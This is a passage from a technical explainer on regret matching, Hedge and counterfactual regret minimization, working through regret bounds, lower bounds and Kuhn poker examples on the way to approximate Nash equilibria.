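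The same improvement holds when the learner is judged by its expected payoff. The vector r_t is then a weighted average of the vectors that would result from drawing each action, with the probabilities p_t as weights. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. The squared length of r_t is therefore at most (|A| − 1)Δ², and the rest of the proof goes through as before:

average regret after T rounds ≤ Δ√(|A| − 1) / √T

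For two actions, this halves the number of rounds needed for a given guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, the bound reaches 0.1 after 800 rounds instead of 1,200. With 1,000 actions, the reduction is only 0.1 percent.

### The best possible dependence on the number of actions

Seldin describes the standard argument for a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. Each action's payoff in each round is 0 or 1, decided by an independent fair coin toss. Every algorithm then has an expected total payoff of T/2. The best action in hindsight has a higher expected total, because its total is the largest of |A| random totals. Its expected lead over T/2 approaches √(T ln|A|/2) as the numbers of rounds and actions grow, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller regret in the limit.

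Convergence to the limit is slow. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, each action's total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The highest total is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, or 162, above the mean, while the formula gives 186.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, √(T ln|A|/2) is also the bound for tuned Hedge, so with many actions no algorithm can do better than Hedge in the worst case. The optimal rules for two and three actions are known, and their worst-case regret is lower than Hedge's by a constant factor.

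The table compares the factors that multiply Δ/√T in the bounds on average regret, which are √(|A| − 1) for regret matching and √(ln|A|/2) for tuned Hedge. The last column is the square of their ratio, which is how many times as many rounds regret matching needs for the same guarantee.

| Number of actions | Factor for regret matching | Factor for tuned Hedge | Ratio of rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
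| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.9 | 289 |

When there are few actions, the comparison depends on the constants. With the sharper constants in the table, Hedge has the smaller bound for any number of actions. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) gives factors of √|A| for a strategy based on approachability and 2√(ln|A|) for exponential weights (Hedge), and with these factors the approachability strategy would appear better for up to eight actions.

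*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) writes the two bounds in the same form. Each has a first term with η in the denominator, plus a second term that is η times a weighted sum of squared payoffs. For Hedge, the numerator of the first term is ln|A|, and each squared payoff is weighted by the probability of its action, so a bad action that the learner rarely plays adds almost nothing. For regret matching, the numerator is only 1, but the weights are larger by a factor of about |A|, and an action counts in full even when the learner never plays it.

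Other papers explain the difference by how distance is measured. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) argues that Euclidean length is the wrong measure for minimizing external regret, because external regret is the largest entry of the regret vector, while the length depends on every entry. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* also attributes the factor √|A| to Euclidean length. Approachability algorithms that measure distance by the largest entry instead recover the logarithm.

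### Is √|A| real or an artefact of the proof?

A bound based on an unsuitable measure could overstate the worst-case regret of regret matching. For Hedge, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that the worst-case regret with an even number of actions, including just two, is √(T ln|A|/2) as T grows. Varying the learning rate over time can reduce this by at most a third.

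Their adversary first divides the actions into two equal groups and repeats a loop in which each group in turn gets a payoff of 1. After many loops, it picks one action and gives a payoff only to that action until the end. The two phases correspond to the two terms in Hedge's bound. When the second group's turn comes in each loop, Hedge slightly favours the first, which adds about η/8 per round to the regret. In the final phase, Hedge takes time to move its probability to the chosen action, which adds about ln|A|/η in total.

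No comparable result for the regret of regret matching seems to have been published. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a lower bound for the rule, but it is on the number of rounds two players with identical payoffs need to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. They can need exponentially many, because an action may build up a very negative regret before it becomes the right choice. The argument below is therefore a derivation rather than a published theorem. It applies when |A| is small compared with T.

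Suppose first that each action pays 0 or Δ each round, depending on a coin toss. After t rounds, an action's total payoff typically differs from its expected value by about Δ√t/2. With many actions, the learner spreads its probability widely, so its own total stays close to the expected value. About half of the actions then have positive regret, and the squared length of the vector v_t of positive regrets is about (|A|/2)·(Δ²t/4) = |A|Δ²t/8. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the length is about 354Δ, while the largest single regret is only about 125Δ.

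In the second phase, the adversary gives the action with the largest regret a payoff of Δ in every round and the others a payoff of zero. The learner gradually moves its probability to this action, whose regret rises while the other regrets fall. As the previous section showed, v_t never gets shorter under regret matching. Once only the favoured action has positive regret, its regret equals the length of v_t, which was previously spread over some fifty actions. The external regret is then at least 354Δ.

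The second phase must also fit within the T rounds. In each round, the favoured action's regret grows by exactly Δ relative to every other regret. If another regret is still positive after m rounds, the favoured action's regret must be larger than mΔ. It can't exceed the upper bound Δ√((|A| − 1)T), so the phase lasts at most about √(|A|T) rounds, which is a small fraction of T if |A| is much smaller than T.

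Replacing the coin tosses with the alternating teams of Gravin and colleagues removes chance from the argument and gives a better constant. With an even number of actions, all regrets are equal after every second round. They are Δ/2 after two rounds, Δ after four and 5Δ/4 after six. If every regret is cΔ, two more rounds raise it to (c + 1/(4c))Δ, so c² grows by at least 1/2. For every even t ≥ 4, each regret after t rounds is therefore at least Δ√t/2, and v_t has length at least Δ√(|A|t)/2.

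With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds of this leave every action with a regret of about 50Δ. About 500 more rounds with a single winning action then raise the external regret to at least 500Δ. Regret matching's upper bound for 10,500 rounds is about 1,020Δ, while the regret of Hedge tuned for that many rounds is at most about 155Δ. An adversary could write down the whole sequence in advance.

The factor √|A| is therefore a property of regret matching itself. When |A| is even and small compared with T, the worst-case regret is between roughly 0.5·Δ√(|A|T) and Δ√(|A|T). Even with two actions, the alternating teams can cause a regret of about 0.71·Δ√T, while tuned Hedge's regret is at most 0.59·Δ√T.

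A sequence like this is unlikely to arise by accident, because the action that ends up best must not stand out until shortly before the end. In self-play, the payoffs come from another learner, not from an adversary who plans such a sequence. Even when both players learn, some dependence on the number of actions remains. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves lower bounds for this case that grow with the logarithm of that number.

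### Raising regrets to a higher power

A small change to regret matching's formula can bring its bound closer to Hedge's logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. Hart and Mas-Colell's family of rules includes some that play each action with probability proportional to a power of its positive regret. If that power is q − 1, then q = 2 gives ordinary regret matching. With q = 4, a learner whose regrets are 2 and 1 cubes them to get 8 and 1, so it plays the two actions with probabilities 8/9 and 1/9 instead of 2/3 and 1/3.

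The matching proof replaces Euclidean length with the q-norm, which is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the entries. As q increases, the q-norm gets closer to the largest entry. A thousand regrets of 1 have a Euclidean length of about 32, but their q-norm is only about 1.7 when q is 12.7. An adversary gains much less by moving them all into one action. The price is a factor of q − 1 in front of each round's contribution to the squared norm, because the exact expansion of a square is no longer available. For q ≥ 2, Marks obtains

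average regret after T rounds ≤ Δ·√(q − 1)·(|A| − 1)^(1/q) / √T

When q is close to 2 ln|A|, the second factor is close to √e, about 1.65, and the whole bound grows like √(ln|A|). For 1,000 actions, the best choice is q ≈ 12.7, which reduces the overall factor from 32 to 5.9. Tuned Hedge has a lower factor of 1.9, but the power rule is still scale-invariant and requires only the number of actions, not Δ or T.

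Going below q = 2 doesn't help. Marks shows that the bound then falls only like T^(1/q − 1), which is T^(−1/3) for q = 1.5. At q = 1 the learner plays all actions with positive regret with equal probability, however large their regrets are, and the bound doesn't fall as T grows.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2003), in *Potential-Based Algorithms in On-Line Prediction and Game Theory*, had obtained nearly the same bounds for q ≥ 2, with |A| in place of |A| − 1. The errata to their 2006 book, *Prediction, learning, and games*, credit Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks with noticing that the book's general theorem did not apply to this potential. The theorem requires a twice-differentiable potential, and this one is not twice differentiable when some regret is exactly zero. The corrected proof replaces √(q − 1) with √q, which makes the bound for ordinary regret matching √2 times larger. The approach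 of Greenwald and colleagues also covers potentials like this one, and Marks's version keeps the factor √(q − 1).

### Decisions with few actions

For up to eight actions, no value of q above 2 improves Marks's bound. With ten actions, the best choice is q ≈ 2.9, which lowers the factor from 3 to 2.94. In limit poker, a player has at most three options: fold, call or raise. Switching to tuned Hedge would roughly halve the regret bound there, but would require choosing a learning rate. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) describes the bounds of regret matching as "not quite optimal" and the algorithm as "often exceptionally effective in practice".

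No-limit poker is a harder case because a player can bet any number of chips. In Schmid's example, a stack of 20,000 chips allows about 20,000 actions. The factor would be 141 for regret matching and 2.2 for tuned Hedge. Solvers have usually avoided decisions this large by considering only a few of the possible bets.

The difference is greatest when a whole game is written as a single matrix. In one-card poker, tuned Hedge would need about 14,400 rounds to guarantee ten cents per hand, while regret matching would need 107 billion. But each round of Hedge would still update 67 million weights, so the logarithm alone does not make the matrix practical. With a separate learner at each information set, each learner has only two actions, so the action factor in its regret-matching bound is 1.

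## What does the bound say at a single decision point in a game?

Unlike the repeated choices discussed so far, a decision point in poker comes up only in some hands, and what an action earns there depends on hidden cards and later moves. CFR handles this by running regret matching at each information set on a weighted payoff, the counterfactual value. This turns the decision into an ordinary repeated choice, so the bound holds there, often with a far smaller payoff range than that of the whole game.

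### Kuhn poker

Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card. The first player then checks or bets one chip, and the betting can go in five ways:

| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
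| check | check | – | higher card wins 1 chip |
| check | bet | fold | second player wins 1 chip |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bet | fold | – | first player wins 1 chip |
| bet | call | – | higher card wins 2 chips |

There are six possible deals, and a hand can unfold in 30 ways. Each player has six information sets, two for each card. Payoffs run from −2 to 2, so the game's range Δ is 4.

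If both players play optimally, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Kuhn found that the second player has only one optimal strategy. In it, the second player bluffs with the jack by betting a third of the time after a check, and calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. The example below follows the second player's decision when holding the queen and facing a bet.

### The counterfactual value of an action

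This information set contains two positions, because the first player may hold the jack or the king. Calling wins 2 chips in one position and loses 2 in the other, so its value depends on how likely each position is. In general, the counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ w(h)·u(h, a)

where the sum runs over the positions h in I. The term u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff if the hand has reached h, the player takes action a, and everyone follows their current strategy from then on. The weight w(h) is the product of the probabilities of all chance and opponent moves on the way to h. It leaves out the player's own moves on that path. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain that this treats the player as having deliberately played to reach the information set, hence the word "counterfactual".

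Suppose both players have played every action with equal probability in round 1. Each of the two deals has probability 1/6, and the first player bets half the time, so each position has a weight of 1/12. The counterfactual values are

fold: 1/12·(−1) + 1/12·(−1) = −1/6

call: 1/12·2 + 1/12·(−2) = 0

The second player folded and called with probability 1/2 each, so the current strategy's value is −1/12. The regrets are therefore −1/12 for folding and +1/12 for calling. Only calling has positive regret, so the second player calls with probability 1 in round 2.

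Over T rounds, the average immediate counterfactual regret at I is

(1/T) · max over a of Σ [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)]

where v_t(I) is the value of the strategy the player used in round t. The regret is "immediate" because it compares actions at I alone and leaves the player's later decisions as they were.

Zinkevich and colleagues calculate the same quantity in two steps. They first find the expected payoff given that the hand reaches I, which is −1 for folding and 0 for calling. They then multiply the difference between these payoffs by w(I), the total weight of the positions in I, which is 1/6 here. Many later papers use the weighted values directly, including Brown and Sandholm's *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016). *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) points out that the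 weighted form avoids a division by zero. If chance and the opponent never lead to I, the conditional payoff is undefined, but the counterfactual value is zero.

### Why this is an ordinary repeated choice

At an information set, the learner's actions are the |A(I)| moves available there, and their payoffs are the counterfactual values v_t(I, a).

Perfect recall makes this match the repeated choice of the earlier sections exactly. The weights w(h) contain only moves by chance and the opponent, so the player's strategy at I doesn't affect them. A player who remembers earlier moves also can't return to the same information set later in the hand, so whatever follows action a depends on strategies at other information sets. Changing the learner's distribution p_t therefore changes only how much weight each v_t(I, a) gets, and

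v_t(I) = Σ p_t(a)·v_t(I, a)

The regrets then have the same form as before, and regret matching needs no modification.

The first player in Kuhn poker has six such learners, and their distributions together make up the player's strategy for the whole game. Farina notes in *Learning in extensive-form games* that CFR can use any no-regret learner, though regret matching and RM+ are popular.

A program can compute all the payoffs in one pass through the tree. On the way down, it multiplies the probabilities of the moves to get the weights. On the way back up, it averages the payoffs that follow each action.

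### Why the weight leaves out the player's own moves

A player's own strategy often avoids an information set completely. In round 2 of CFR on Kuhn poker, the first player bets with every card, because betting did better than checking against the uniform play of round 1. The first player therefore never has to answer a bet. With the queen, the counterfactual values of that decision are still −1/3 for folding and 0 for calling, because the second player would now bet after every check. The learner at that information set therefore keeps updating its regrets, even though the first player's current strategy never reaches it.

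*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the weighting is used so that updates don't vanish at information sets the player rarely visits. An invented example shows what could go wrong otherwise. A player either stops, which is worth 0, or continues to a choice between left and right. In round 1, the opponent's strategy makes left worth −1 and right −2. From round 2 onwards, left is still worth −1 but right is worth 10.

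The player starts with equal probabilities. After round 1, stopping has a regret of 0.75 and continuing has a regret of −0.75, so the player stops with certainty in round 2. At the later choice, only left has positive regret. If the regrets there were also weighted by the player's own probability of continuing, each new regret would now be multiplied by zero and the totals would never change again. The player would value continuing at −1 forever and miss out on 10 chips per round.

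With counterfactual values, the regret for right rises to 10.5 in round 2. In round 3 the player would go right at the later choice with 95 percent probability, which makes continuing worth 9.5. In round 4 the player continues with 91 percent probability.

Some methods use values that do include the player's own probabilities. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) use them in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* because a program can estimate them by playing random hands. Their algorithm has to make each player explore so that every information set keeps a positive probability of being reached.

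Perfect recall also ensures that all positions in an information set share the same history of the player's own moves. The probability of those moves is therefore the same for each position, and leaving it out does not change the relative likelihood of the hidden cards. The second player's belief about whether the opponent holds the jack or the king depends only on the deal and on how the opponent bets.

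The opponent's and chance's probabilities must stay in for that reason, and also because the average loss from a mistake depends on them. A mistake that loses an extra chip in a situation the opponent allows once in a thousand hands loses an average of a thousandth of a chip per hand. If the opponent never allows the situation, the regrets there don't change. This happens in round 2 of the example, when the first player always bets and the second player learns nothing about how to respond to a check. Programs can therefore save time by skipping parts of the tree that the opponent never enters. Brown and Sandholm cite a 30-fold improvement from such pruning in some games.

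### The local bound and the local range

Since the decision at I is an ordinary repeated choice, the bound for regret matching applies to it:

average immediate counterfactual regret at I ≤ Δ_I√|A(I)| / √T

The local range Δ_I is the largest difference in a single round between the counterfactual values of two actions at I. To find it for the queen facing a bet, let x be the probability that the first player bets with the jack and y the probability of betting with the king. Folding is then worth −(x + y)/6 and calling (2x − 2y)/6, so calling is better by

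(3x − y)/6

This difference is largest, at 1/2, when the first player always bets with the jack and never with the king. It is smallest, at −1/6, in the opposite case. Δ_I is therefore 1/2, while the range for the whole game is 4. The local bound is about 0.71/√T, while the game's range would give 5.66/√T. The number of rounds needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of the range, so using the local range reduces that number by a factor of 64.

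The same calculation gives the following local ranges for the other information sets. They allow for any opponent strategy and any later decisions by the player.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's opening move | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| First player, facing a bet after checking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second player, after a check | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second player, facing a bet | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

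None of them exceeds 1, because a player gets any particular card with probability 1/3 and the payoffs of two actions against a given opposing card never differ by more than 3 chips.

The probability of the cards makes a much greater difference in larger games. In an appendix, Zinkevich and colleagues bound the local range in poker by the probability that chance deals the relevant cards, multiplied by the range of the whole game. They give the whole range for two-player limit Texas hold'em as 48 small bets, where a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two betting rounds. A player gets a particular pair of private cards with probability 1 in 1,326, so the local range before any shared cards appear is at most 0.036 small bets. For one exact combination of private and shared cards in the last betting round, it is less than a billionth of a small bet.

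These small ranges measure regret per hand, including all the hands in which the situation doesn't come up, so they do not mean that the player decides more accurately in rare situations. If w(I) is the same in every round, dividing both sides of the inequality by it gives the regret per hand that does reach I, and rare situations no longer have a smaller bound. Regret matching is scale-invariant, so it would play the same way without the constant factor. The weights affect its play only when the opponent's strategy changes, because rounds in which the opponent's strategy makes I more likely then count for more.

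Published statements of the local bound often use a larger range. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) and *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (2024) use the range of the whole game. Brown and Sandholm use the range of final payoffs still possible from I, without weighting it by the probability of reaching I. For the jack facing a bet, their range is 1, because the player can lose only 1 or 2 chips. For the queen it is 4, the same as for the whole game, because a call can win or lose 2 chips. All of these bounds are valid, but they don't reflect how little is at stake at most individual decisions.

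The 2007 paper's main version of the bound, Theorem 4, also uses the range of the whole game, Δ. It says that the average immediate counterfactual regret is at most Δ√|A_i|/√T, where |A_i| is the largest number of actions at any of the player's decisions. The theorem is correct, but its proof in the longer technical report contains a slip. Zinkevich and colleagues first obtain Δ√|A(I)|/√T from the bound for regret matching, then replace it with Δ|A_i|/√T, dropping the square root. This inequality is true but too weak to prove the theorem. With three actions, for example, its factor is 3 instead of about 1.73. Keeping the square root repairs the proof.

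### Payoffs that change as other decisions improve

The payoffs at one information set depend on the strategies of the learners at the other information sets, and those strategies change every round. The table shows the first four rounds of CFR at the information set where a player holds the queen and faces a bet. Both players update all their strategies at the end of each round. In each pair of values, the first is for folding and the second is for calling.

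| Round | First player bets with jack, king | Counterfactual values | Second player's strategy | Cumulative regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −0.167, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | −0.083, 0.083 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | −0.333, 0 | 0, 1 | −0.417, 0.083 |
| 3 | 3/8, 3/4 | −0.188, −0.125 | 0, 1 | −0.479, 0.083 |
| 4 | 0, 1/3 | −0.056, −0.111 | 0, 1 | −0.424, 0.083 |

In round 2 the first player bluffs with every jack, but the second player now calls with both the queen and the king, so each bluff loses 2 chips. The first player bluffs less in round 3 and stops in round 4, when a bet can only mean the king. Folding is then better than calling for the first time, but the second player still calls because folding did much worse in the earlier rounds. If the first player kept betting only with the king, the regret for folding would eventually overtake the regret for calling.

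At an equilibrium, calling and folding are worth the same to the second player. The formula (3x − y)/6 is zero when the first player bets with the jack a third as often as with the king. In Kuhn's solution, every optimal strategy for the first player has this ratio.

After four rounds the average regret at this information set is about 0.021, compared with a bound of 0.354. The bound would hold even if the first player had changed strategy in a more damaging way, because the proof allows any sequence of payoffs. The adversary at one information set can include every other learner in the game, even those that make the same player's later decisions.

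The proof requires only that the learner has the exact counterfactual values and that these values stay within the local range. The rules of the game keep them in this range because they limit the final payoffs and fix the probabilities of the cards. The local bound therefore holds even if the opponent doesn't use regret matching and the player's strategy is poor at other decision points.

Because the learners are independent, each one also doesn't use information that might help it. Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* that the payoffs at one information set depend strongly on the strategies at others. They trained a neural network that combines information from all the decision points. Their methods converged considerably faster than standard ones on the kinds of games used for training, which included the last betting round of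 poker.

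## How do the local bounds give an approximate equilibrium of the whole game?

Theorem 3 of Zinkevich and colleagues shows that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the immediate counterfactual regrets at all the player's information sets, with negative ones counted as zero. This holds even when a better strategy would change several decisions at once. In Kuhn poker, for example, checking with a king earns the most if the player also calls the bet that may follow. The local bounds therefore add up to a bound for the whole game. In a two-player zero-sum game, this makes the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

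### From the last decisions upward

Let R(I, a) be the total counterfactual regret of action a at information set I, which is the sum of v_t(I, a) − v_t(I) over all rounds. The immediate regret R(I) is the largest R(I, a) over all actions a. The proof also uses the full regret F(I), the most the player could have gained by changing the strategy at I and at every decision that can follow it.

At the player's last decision in a hand nothing follows, so F(I) = R(I). At an earlier decision, a player who switches to action a can also play differently afterwards. The switch alone gains R(I, a), and the later changes gain F(I′) at each information set I′ that can come next after a. These gains simply add up, because the counterfactual values at I′ already include the probability that chance and the opponents lead there. The best choice of a then gives

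F(I) = max over a of [R(I, a) + Σ F(I′)]

In poker, chance moves first and a player may face any of several first decisions. Zinkevich and colleagues handle this by adding an artificial information set at the start of the game, with only one action. Its own regret is zero, and its full regret is the player's overall regret.

The table applies the formula to the first player in Kuhn poker after the first two rounds of CFR. Regrets are in sixths of a chip because each deal has probability 1/6.

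| Card | Regret for betting | Regret for checking | Regret when facing a bet after checking | Full regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 (fold) | 1.75 |
| Queen | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 (call) | 0.75 |
| King | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 (call) | 1.75 |

With the jack, checking in both rounds would have gained 1.25, and folding to every bet would have gained another 0.5. With the king, betting has the larger regret of the two opening actions, but checking and then calling would have gained even more. The overall regret is 4.25/6, or about 0.71 chips. A direct comparison with the best fixed strategy for the two rounds gives the same number.

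Theorem 3 replaces this exact formula with a simpler upper bound. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so R(I) can stand in for R(I, a) outside the maximum. The bound then includes the information sets that follow every action, not only those that follow the best one. With x⁺ for the larger of x and zero, this gives

F(I)⁺ ≤ R(I)⁺ + Σ F(I′)⁺

where the sum now runs over all information sets that can come next after I. Applying the inequality first to the last decisions and then to earlier ones, up to the start of the game, gives the theorem:

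overall regret ≤ Σ R(I)⁺

For the first player in the table, the right side is 5.25 sixths, or 0.875 chips. It is larger than the true regret because, for the queen and the king, it combines the regret for betting with a later regret that matters only to a player who checks. The second player acts only once per hand, so the theorem holds with equality, and both sides are 3.25 sixths, or about 0.54 chips.

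The positive parts matter when a learner beats every fixed action at some information set. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 0 or continue to a choice between left and right. If the player always continued for 20 rounds, always going left or always going right would lose 20 chips, but the learner switched at good moments and would lose only 10. Its regret is −10. If the player actually continued half the time, stopping has a regret of 5. The overall regret is also 5, because the best fixed strategy stops and never reaches the later choice. Adding the two local regrets without taking positive parts would give −5, which is too low to bound the overall regret. Regret matching never has negative immediate regret, but the theorem applies to any learner.

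### What perfect recall contributes

The proof relies on perfect recall in two places. First, all of the value at I′ must come from hands that passed through I and action a. If the player could forget earlier moves, some positions in I′ might follow a different action, and F(I′) would include gains that the player cannot get by switching to action a. Second, the player must be able to improve each branch separately. Under perfect recall, decisions that follow different actions or different observations never share an information set, so the best strategy in one branch does not restrict the strategy in another, and the sum counts no information set twice.

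The theorem can fail without this condition. For example, a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, chooses again, and earns 1 chip if the two choices match. If a separate learner makes each choice and both start with equal probabilities, each learner's two actions have the same expected payoff, so neither learner ever changes its probabilities. The player earns half a chip per round on average, while going left both times would earn a whole chip. The overall regret over T rounds is therefore T/2, even though both local regrets are zero.

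Merging information sets in ways that break perfect recall can still be useful because it saves memory. *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) explains that the number of decision points grows exponentially with the number of moves a player must remember. The paper's algorithm, CFR+IRA, starts from a heavily merged game and compares its progress with the theoretical regret bound for the original game. When progress is slower than the bound allows, the algorithm splits some of the merged sets again, which restores convergence to an equilibrium of the original game. In experiments, the final merged game had as few as 0.9 percent of the original information sets.

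### The bound for the whole game

The rest of the derivation is addition. With regret matching at every information set, the average immediate regret at I is at most Δ_I√|A(I)|/√T, and this bound is never negative. Summing over the player's information sets gives

average overall regret ≤ Σ Δ_I√|A(I)| / √T ≤ Δ·N·√|A| / √T

Here N is the number of information sets the player has, |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them, and Δ is the payoff range of the whole game. The last expression is the second part of Theorem 4 in Zinkevich and colleagues' paper.

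In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, N is 6 and |A| is 2, so this bound is about 33.9/√T for either player. The local ranges from the previous section add up to 4.67 for the first player and 3.33 for the second, which lowers the bounds to 6.6/√T and 4.7/√T.

The bound still falls like 1/√T, but the constant can be very large. The bound is proportional to N, the number of information sets, so doubling N quadruples the number of rounds needed to reach the same bound.

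### Is the linear factor necessary?

The bound in Theorem 3 includes every information set, whereas the exact formula includes only those that a single plan can reach. In *Regret Circuits* (2018), Farina, Kroer and Sandholm derive CFR from general rules for combining learners, and two of these rules explain the difference. If chance or an opponent determines which decision comes next, the player needs a strategy for each possible decision, and the combined regret is the sum of the regrets at those decisions. If the player's own action determines which decision comes next, the combined regret is at most the regret for choosing that action plus the largest regret among the branches.

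Branching through the player's own actions therefore increases the regret bound much less than Theorem 4 suggests. A player who makes ten two-way choices in a row, learning nothing new along the way, has 1,023 information sets. Any one plan reaches only ten of them, so the factor of 1,023 can fall to 10.

The counterfactual weights allow a further improvement. Take the K information sets at which a given plan might make, say, its second decision. Only one of them can come up in a hand, so in each round their weights add up to at most 1. The data-dependent bound from the proof of regret matching limits the total regret at I to

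Δ√|A| · √(Σ w_t(I)²)

where w_t(I) is the weight of I in round t. These bounds add up to the most when each set has all the weight in an equal share of the rounds. Each square root is then √(T/K), and the K of them add up to √(KT) instead of K√T. Suppose the player makes at most D decisions in a hand, and a plan reaches at most M information sets. Adding up the D stages gives

average overall regret ≤ Δ√|A| · √(D·M) / √T

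For the first player in Kuhn poker, D is 2 and M is 6, so the factor of 6 drops to about 3.5. The reduction is even larger if chance alone determines the weights, as it does for a player's cards in poker.

CFR with regret matching already has the smaller regret, without any change to the algorithm. The linear factor in the bound comes from adding up worst cases that can't all occur together.

A different algorithm can also improve the dependence on the number of actions. Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024), in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, analyse KOMWU, which is equivalent to running Hedge over all of a player's plans but doesn't list them. Each round takes time proportional to the size of the game. Its average regret is of order Δ√(ln P)/√T, where P is the number of plans that differ in how they actually play. The first player in Kuhn poker has 27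 such plans, because with each of three cards the player can bet, check and then fold, or check and then call. In general, ln P is at most M·ln|A|. Fan and colleagues note that variants of CFR have weaker guarantees but are still widely used because they perform better in practice.

Recent lower bounds show that little improvement on this is possible. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (Fan, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) considers learners who choose from any set of P vectors of d zeros and ones, which includes the plans in a game. No algorithm can guarantee total regret below the order of √(T·ln P/ln d), so Hedge is always within a factor of about √(ln d) of the best possible. For some sets, another algorithm does better than Hedge by exactly this factor. The proof shows that the learner can set about ln P/ln d of the coordinates in every possible combination.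 The adversary then makes each of these coordinates a separate guessing game.

In *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration*, Soleymani, Fan and colleagues (2026) close the gap for trees of decisions that come from games with perfect recall. They prove that in every such tree, any learner can suffer total regret of the order of √(T·ln P) once T is large enough. The usual argument does not carry over directly, because it sets each option's payoff by an independent coin toss in every round, and the payoffs of plans are not independent. For example, two plans that differ only in how they play the queen earn the same with a jack.

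The adversary uses coin tosses only to set the payoffs at the ends of the tree. It picks the player's next decision at random, choosing each branch with probability proportional to the logarithm of its number of plans. Every plan, and therefore every learner, then has an expected payoff of zero. The main difficulty is showing that enough plans are sufficiently different for the best one to come out ahead by about √(T·ln P).

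A player who acts once per hand, at one of N information sets with |A| actions each, has |A|^N plans, so no learner can guarantee average regret below the order of Δ√(N·ln|A|)/√T. The CFR bound derived above is Δ√(N·|A|)/√T. Both grow as √N, so CFR's dependence on N cannot be improved in such games. The CFR bound is larger only because it has |A| in place of ln|A|, and regret matching has the same gap at a single decision. In games where players act many times per hand, the CFR bound has an extra factor of up to √D.

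### From regret to equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the two players' average regrets. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff, x̄ and ȳ the average strategies, and ū the first player's average payoff during the T rounds. By the definition of regret,

max over x of u(x, ȳ) = ū + (first player's average regret)

min over y of u(x̄, y) = ū − (second player's average regret)

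The Nash gap is the first line minus the second. The payoff ū cancels because the game is zero-sum, so if both average regrets are at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε. The gap is also the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategies. Neither gain can be negative, so each is at most 2ε, and the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

Kuhn poker also shows why ε is not enough. After two rounds, the average regrets are 0.354 chips for the first player and 0.271 for the second, so the gap is 0.625. By switching to a best response against the other's average strategy, the first player could gain 0.281 and the second could gain 0.344. The second player's possible gain is larger than their regret because they earned 0.104 chips per hand during learning, but their average strategy earns only 0.031 against the first player's average strategy. The two gains still add up to the same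 total as the two regrets.

The identity requires the right kind of average. At information set I, the average strategy plays action a with probability

Σ π_t(I)·σ_t(I, a) / Σ π_t(I)

where σ_t(I, a) is the probability of a in round t, and π_t(I) is the probability that the player's own earlier moves in round t lead to I. This weight is the factor that counterfactual values leave out.

The average strategy should behave like a player who picks one of the T rounds at random and uses that round's strategy for an entire hand. Suppose that in Kuhn poker the first player checks half the time in round 1 and always bets in round 2. A player who picks one of these two rounds and faces a bet after checking must have picked round 1. The average strategy therefore calls with the queen 50 percent of the time, as in round 1. A plain average of the two rounds would call 75 percent of the time, because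 it would also count round 2, in which the player planned to call but never checked.

A plain average can be much worse than any of the strategies it averages. Suppose a player alternates between two strategies. One stops at once but would go left if play continued, and the other continues and goes right. Going left loses 10 chips, but neither strategy ever does so. The plain average continues half the time and then goes left half the time, which loses 2.5 chips per hand on average. The weighted average always goes right after continuing. Plain averages are not always worse. In the Kuhn example, the gap would be 0.54 instead of 0.625, but the identity doesn't apply to plain averages.

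Another way to see this is through the sequence form, which describes a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of the player's own moves. Expected payoffs are linear in these probabilities, so the probabilities are the right quantities to average. Farina and colleagues point out that averaging them gives the same strategy as the weighted formula.

### More players or shared interests

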